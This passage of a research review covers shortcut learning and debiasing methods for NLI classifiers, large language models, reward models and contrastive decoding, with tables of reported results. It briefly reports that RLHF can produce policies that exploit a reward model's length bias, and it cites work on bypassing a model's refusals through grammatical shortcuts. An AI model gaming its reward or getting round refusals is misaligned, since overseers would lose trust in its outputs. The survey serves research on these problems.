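| Training on the intended feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Every method that isn't given the true sources does well on one data set and badly on the other. EIIL looks like a successful debiasing method if tested only on the first. Lin and colleagues conclude that such methods succeed when their built-in assumption happens to fit the data, citing the weak-model approach of Sanh and colleagues as an example. That approach works if the first model relies heavily on the shortcut, which is not guaranteed.

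The same ambiguity exists in text. If "not" occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of them contradictions, and "dreadful" occurs in 1,000 reviews, 900 of them negative, the counts are identical even though "not" is a shortcut and "dreadful" is evidence. Telling them apart takes a person's knowledge that negating a sentence doesn't make it false, while calling a film dreadful does express a low opinion.

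### What information would settle it

Knowing where each example came from can be enough to debias a model, provided the shortcut is more reliable in some sources than in others. IRM penalises a classifier if refitting it to a single source would improve it. In the first account above, a classifier that uses X₂ would treat it as 85% reliable everywhere, but X₂ is 80% reliable in one source and 90% in the other. Refitting the classifier to each source would lower its loss by about 0.01 per example on average. A classifier that uses X₁ gains nothing from refitting, because X₁ is equally reliable in both sources. However, the classifier that uses X₂ has an ordinary loss about 0.14 lower, so the penalty needs a weight of more than about 14 before the classifier that uses X₁ has the lower total loss.

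The ZIN method uses other information about each example, such as the date or place of collection, in place of recorded sources. It learns to group the examples so that the penalty is as large as possible, while a second model learns features that keep the penalty small. Lin and colleagues prove that the method finds the intended features if this extra information meets certain conditions, and fails if it doesn't.

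MNLI records the genre of each premise, but if the same annotators wrote hypotheses for every genre and had the same habits in each, "not" would predict contradiction about equally well in all of them, and comparing genres wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Annotator identities are more promising, since people differ in how often they negate a sentence to produce a contradiction. But Sanh and colleagues note that the details of an annotation procedure may be private.

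Altered examples can supply the missing information. If someone changes the evidence for a claim so that the label flips while the claim stays the same, as in FEVER-Symmetric, the pair shows that the claim alone can't determine the label. A small labelled sample from the setting where people will use the model serves a similar purpose, because a shortcut that fails there shows up as a difference in accuracy. Both approaches need someone who knows the task to write or label examples. That person doesn't have to name the shortcut, but the alterations have to make it fail, and it would still work on a sample from the same source as the training data.

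## Applying the approach to large generative models and reward models

Most of the text experiments so far use models of about BERT's size, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples to choose among two or three labels. A large language model has billions of parameters, writes free text and often does a task from a prompt alone. Few researchers have tried weak-model debiasing on such models. The clearest test is on reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Contrastive decoding, a text generation method, uses a small model in a similar way.

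### Shortcuts in large language models

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on NLI problems without training them on the task. GPT-4 got about 90% on a sample of HANS, compared with 72.6% for the bias experts, the best of the debiased BERT models. LLaMA2-Chat-13B behaved more like an ordinary BERT, getting over 95% of the entailed pairs right but only 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8% of the counterexamples to the three versions of the overlap rule.

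Yuan and colleagues found that negation misled even GPT-4. When they added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis in a sample of MNLI, which leaves the label unchanged, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The odd wording probably caused part of that drop, because padding the sentences with phrases that contain no negation, such as "red is red", lowered accuracy to 67.4%. When the prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, negation lowered accuracy by 16 points instead of 31.

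It is unclear whether larger models are less prone to shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues found that they were more prone to them when they answered directly. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), which combines several shortcuts in one example, reports the opposite, though even large models score far lower on these examples than on HANS.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight models, most of them newer, by damaging the input. They deleted every noun from both sentences and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

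R = 100 · (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gets 89.3% on intact MNLI and has an R of 70, so it still gets about 72% right when the nouns are removed. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, it gets 61.6% and has an R of 19, so it gets about 39% right without nouns. The 7-billion-parameter version has similar R values. Across the seven models that answer directly, R is between 36 and 70 on MNLI and between 14 and 29 on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, has an R of 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it on only 400 items per task.

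The models might have memorised MNLI during pretraining. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for most of the items, some in the style of MNLI and some without its best-known cues, such as a negation in contradictions. The table gives R for five of the eight models.

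| | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, no cues | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, every model keeps more of its performance on the MNLI-style items, which it can't have memorised. Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes "not", "no" and "never", and reverses this advantage. This pattern fits shortcuts better than memorisation. However, the sets are small, a single volunteer checked most of the labels, and the hypotheses without cues are longer.

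The experiment shows that the models can use these cues when little else remains, but not that they rely on them when the sentences are intact. All eight models score between 93% and 98% on intact items without cues, so they can do the inference. Ordinary BERT's low accuracy on the HANS counterexamples is much stronger evidence of reliance on a shortcut.

Fine-tuning can still teach a large model a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, and that someone can exploit these links to bypass a model's refusals. The paper does not test reasoning models.

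### Reward models that learn to reward length

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people chose the longer answer more often, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the language model's answers then grow longer without getting better.

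The answers are free text, but each comparison has only two outcomes. If r(a) is the reward model's score for answer a, the usual model of preferences is

Pr(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ turns the difference into a probability. Product of experts here amounts to adding the two models' score differences. If d is the main model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and w is the same difference for the weak model, then

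loss = −log σ(d + w)

Suppose the weak model always scores the longer answer 1.5 points higher, and the main model starts by scoring both answers equally (d = 0). If people chose the longer answer, the combined model gives their choice a probability of 0.82, and the gradient on d is −0.18 instead of the usual −0.50. If they chose the shorter one, the probability is 0.18 and the gradient is −0.82. The main model therefore learns more from pairs in which length predicts the wrong choice.

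In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained reward models in a similar way, with a slightly different formula for the combination. Their main model has 7 billion parameters and their weak one has 560 million. The two train together, with a higher learning rate for the weak model. They also add random noise to the weak model's representation of each word, which obscures an answer's meaning but preserves its length. Only the main model supplies rewards during reinforcement learning.

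They applied this to three language models. The table gives the average length of the models' answers, apparently in characters, on a data set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rank correlation between length and reward.

| | Alpaca | LLaMA | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before reinforcement learning | 513 | 468 | 502 |
| Length with an ordinary reward model | 689 | 503 | 513 |
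| Length with product of experts | 586 | 485 | 507 |
| Correlation, ordinary reward model | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Correlation, product of experts | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Product of experts removed 51% to 59% of the growth in length. The new version won 57.5% of human-judged comparisons against Alpaca trained on the ordinary reward model, counting a tie as half a win.

The evidence of better answers is otherwise mixed. Shen and colleagues write that their method achieves higher reward scores, but four of the five reward models they used as judges scored its Alpaca answers on this data set slightly lower than those from ordinary training. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices rose only from 66.9% to 67.5%. The weak model reached about 66.6% in the same comparison, almost as high as an ordinary reward model, so it has probably learned more than length.

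Shen and colleagues claim that the weak model captures the length shortcut "without any prior information about the length of sentences". They gave it no length feature, so the shortcut was unknown in that sense. But they chose the noise so that the weak model would learn length, and length is the only shortcut they tested for. The experiment therefore lies between the known and unknown settings. It doesn't show whether the weak model would also have learned other shortcuts, such as a preference for a confident tone.

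Much of the later work on reward models corrects for a shortcut specified in advance. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a separate model to predict reward from length, then penalises the reward model for any correlation with that prediction. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style features, including paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. Correcting for a known shortcut can still fail on new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model on a benchmark outside the data used to fit the correction. In two other tests, it made no significant difference.

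Other methods look for the shortcut automatically, without a weak model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a procedure in four steps:

1. A trained explainer describes the mechanisms behind the reward model's choices.
2. A filter keeps those that seem unrelated to the quality of an answer.
3. A rewriting step adds such a feature to the rejected answer in a pair, while leaving its content as unchanged as possible.
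4. The reward model trains on these altered pairs.

The second step is needed because training data can't show which features are irrelevant to quality. The third step then creates counterexamples, in which the rejected answer has the feature that used to earn a high score.

*BiasReducer* (2026) learns which superficial attributes influence a reward model's scores, ranks them for each new data set and edits the part of the model that produces the score. Averaged over five reward models, one version improved results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a method can recover the non-spurious factors behind a text even without a proxy for the spurious ones. Lin and colleagues proved that ordinary training data alone isn't enough to tell spurious factors from non-spurious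 ones, so this result must depend on the assumptions Ng and colleagues make about how the data are generated.

### Contrastive decoding

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, use a small model to improve a large one without training either. A language model generates text one token at a time, and always choosing likely tokens tends to produce dull, repetitive text. Small models do this more than large ones. Li and colleagues therefore score each candidate token by how much more likely the large model, the "expert", finds it than the small one, the "amateur":

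score = log (p_expert / p_amateur)

Under product of experts, the ideal main model also divides by the weak model's probabilities, but it divides the probabilities in the training data. The vocabulary replaces the label set, so a task doesn't need a fixed list of answers.

Product of experts changes what the large model learns during training, whereas contrastive decoding uses an expert that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Dividing the expert's probabilities by the amateur's can therefore only bring out what the expert has already learned. Contrastive decoding also requires running the amateur alongside the expert for every token.

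Both methods have trouble when the small model is right. In Li and colleagues' example, the model writes "unicorn" as two tokens. After "unic", both models give the second token a probability of about 0.99, so its score is almost zero and worse tokens can beat it. A nonsensical token can also score very highly if the expert gives it a tiny probability and the amateur gives it a much smaller one. Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely under the expert as its most likely token.

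This rule would limit how well the method corrects for shortcuts. Suppose a pair contains a negation, its correct label is entailment, and the amateur gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The scores below use invented numbers for the expert.

| Expert's probabilities (contradiction, entailment, neutral) | Ratio to the amateur's | Labels the rule allows | Answer |
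|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.78, 5.0, 1.0 | contradiction, entailment | entailment |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 1.06, 0.8, 0.2 | contradiction | contradiction |

In the first row, the expert has some evidence for entailment, and the division amplifies it. In the second, the expert has learned the shortcut thoroughly, and the rule leaves only one label, as it does whenever the expert gives a token a probability above about 0.91. In this row, the ratios favour contradiction even without the rule, because the expert is more confident in the shortcut than the amateur is. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) also warns that the method may amplify biases in the expert.

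Li and colleagues tested the method on news, Wikipedia and story text, with no challenge set for shortcuts. People preferred its output for coherence 2.6 times as often as that of nucleus sampling, a standard method. Quality improved as the size gap between the expert and the amateur grew, for example with 13 billion parameters against 125 million. But a model that only counts short word sequences was too weak to be the amateur, because its mistakes no longer resembled the expert's. A model saved early in training can also serve as the amateur, and this worked best in the 2025 paper on synthetic data, where the models had about 100 million parameters.

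Later researchers have used contrastive decoding to reduce toxic text and false statements. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) apply it to social biases in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*. They train one small model to be biased and another to be anti-biased, and use both to shift a large model's output. They choose the biases (gender, race and religion) in advance, so this is a known-shortcut method.

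### What counts as weak when the main model is pretrained

The usual ways of making a model weak, using fewer parameters or fewer training examples, are hard to apply when fine-tuning a large language model on, say, 2,000 examples. A second copy trained on the same examples would be as strong as the main model, so product of experts would remove much of what the main model could learn from them. A tiny model would be weaker, but it could learn only common shortcuts from so few examples. Neither would be likely to detect a shortcut that the large model learned in pretraining if the fine-tuning data don't contain it.

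The difference between the model before and after fine-tuning offers another starting point. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, take the change in each weight matrix and split it into components ordered by size:

W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Sun and Troitskii keep the first k components and delete the rest, which requires no retraining or group labels. In tests on three instruction-tuned models and four classification data sets, this reduced the gap between groups by a factor of up to five on CivilComments and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. They suggest that the model's response to the shortcut depends on the smaller components, but they call the evidence preliminary.

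*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) is closer to the weak-model approach. Its method first fine-tunes the model normally with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and uses the result to identify the unwanted factor. A second round of fine-tuning then blocks any new reliance on that factor. The method leaves the pretrained model's existing uses of the factor in place, because some may be useful. The tests include fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, and on right-leaning financial advice, which shifts its political slant. Identifying the factor depends on assumptions about the complexity of the task and the strength of the correlation.

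Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trains on a weak model's labels, gives a reason for caution about this approach. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) divides features into easy ones, which the weak model can learn, and hard ones, which it can't. Examples that contain both are valuable because the weak model uses the easy feature to label them correctly, and the strong model can learn the hard feature from them. Product of experts reduces the influence of these examples when the weak model is confident.

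Prompting a model involves no training loss that could be changed. *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) has GPT-4 summarise patterns of bias and puts its descriptions into the prompt. On HANS, this helped with the word-overlap and subsequence heuristics, but without worked examples it didn't help with the constituent heuristic, which concerns complete grammatical units. Including more than two descriptions in the prompt could lower performance.

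*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method, which automatically finds biases in the training data of fine-tuned language models, beat ordinary fine-tuning on the challenge sets HANS and PAWS. Razor, a method based on prior knowledge, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS. These results support looking for shortcuts automatically, though not using a weak model to find them.

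Comparisons of the older methods still use small models. *UNMASK* trains BERT and RoBERTa. Its BERT scores 52.4% on HANS with ordinary training, 58.2% with Just Train Twice and 63.8% with product of experts, averaged over three runs. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses a model's mistakes to propose shortcuts, then tests each one by editing the input to see whether the output changes. When he trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, only stylistic features passed this test. The search raised accuracy from 59.0% to 62.8%, while training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting, without a search, reached 64.7%.
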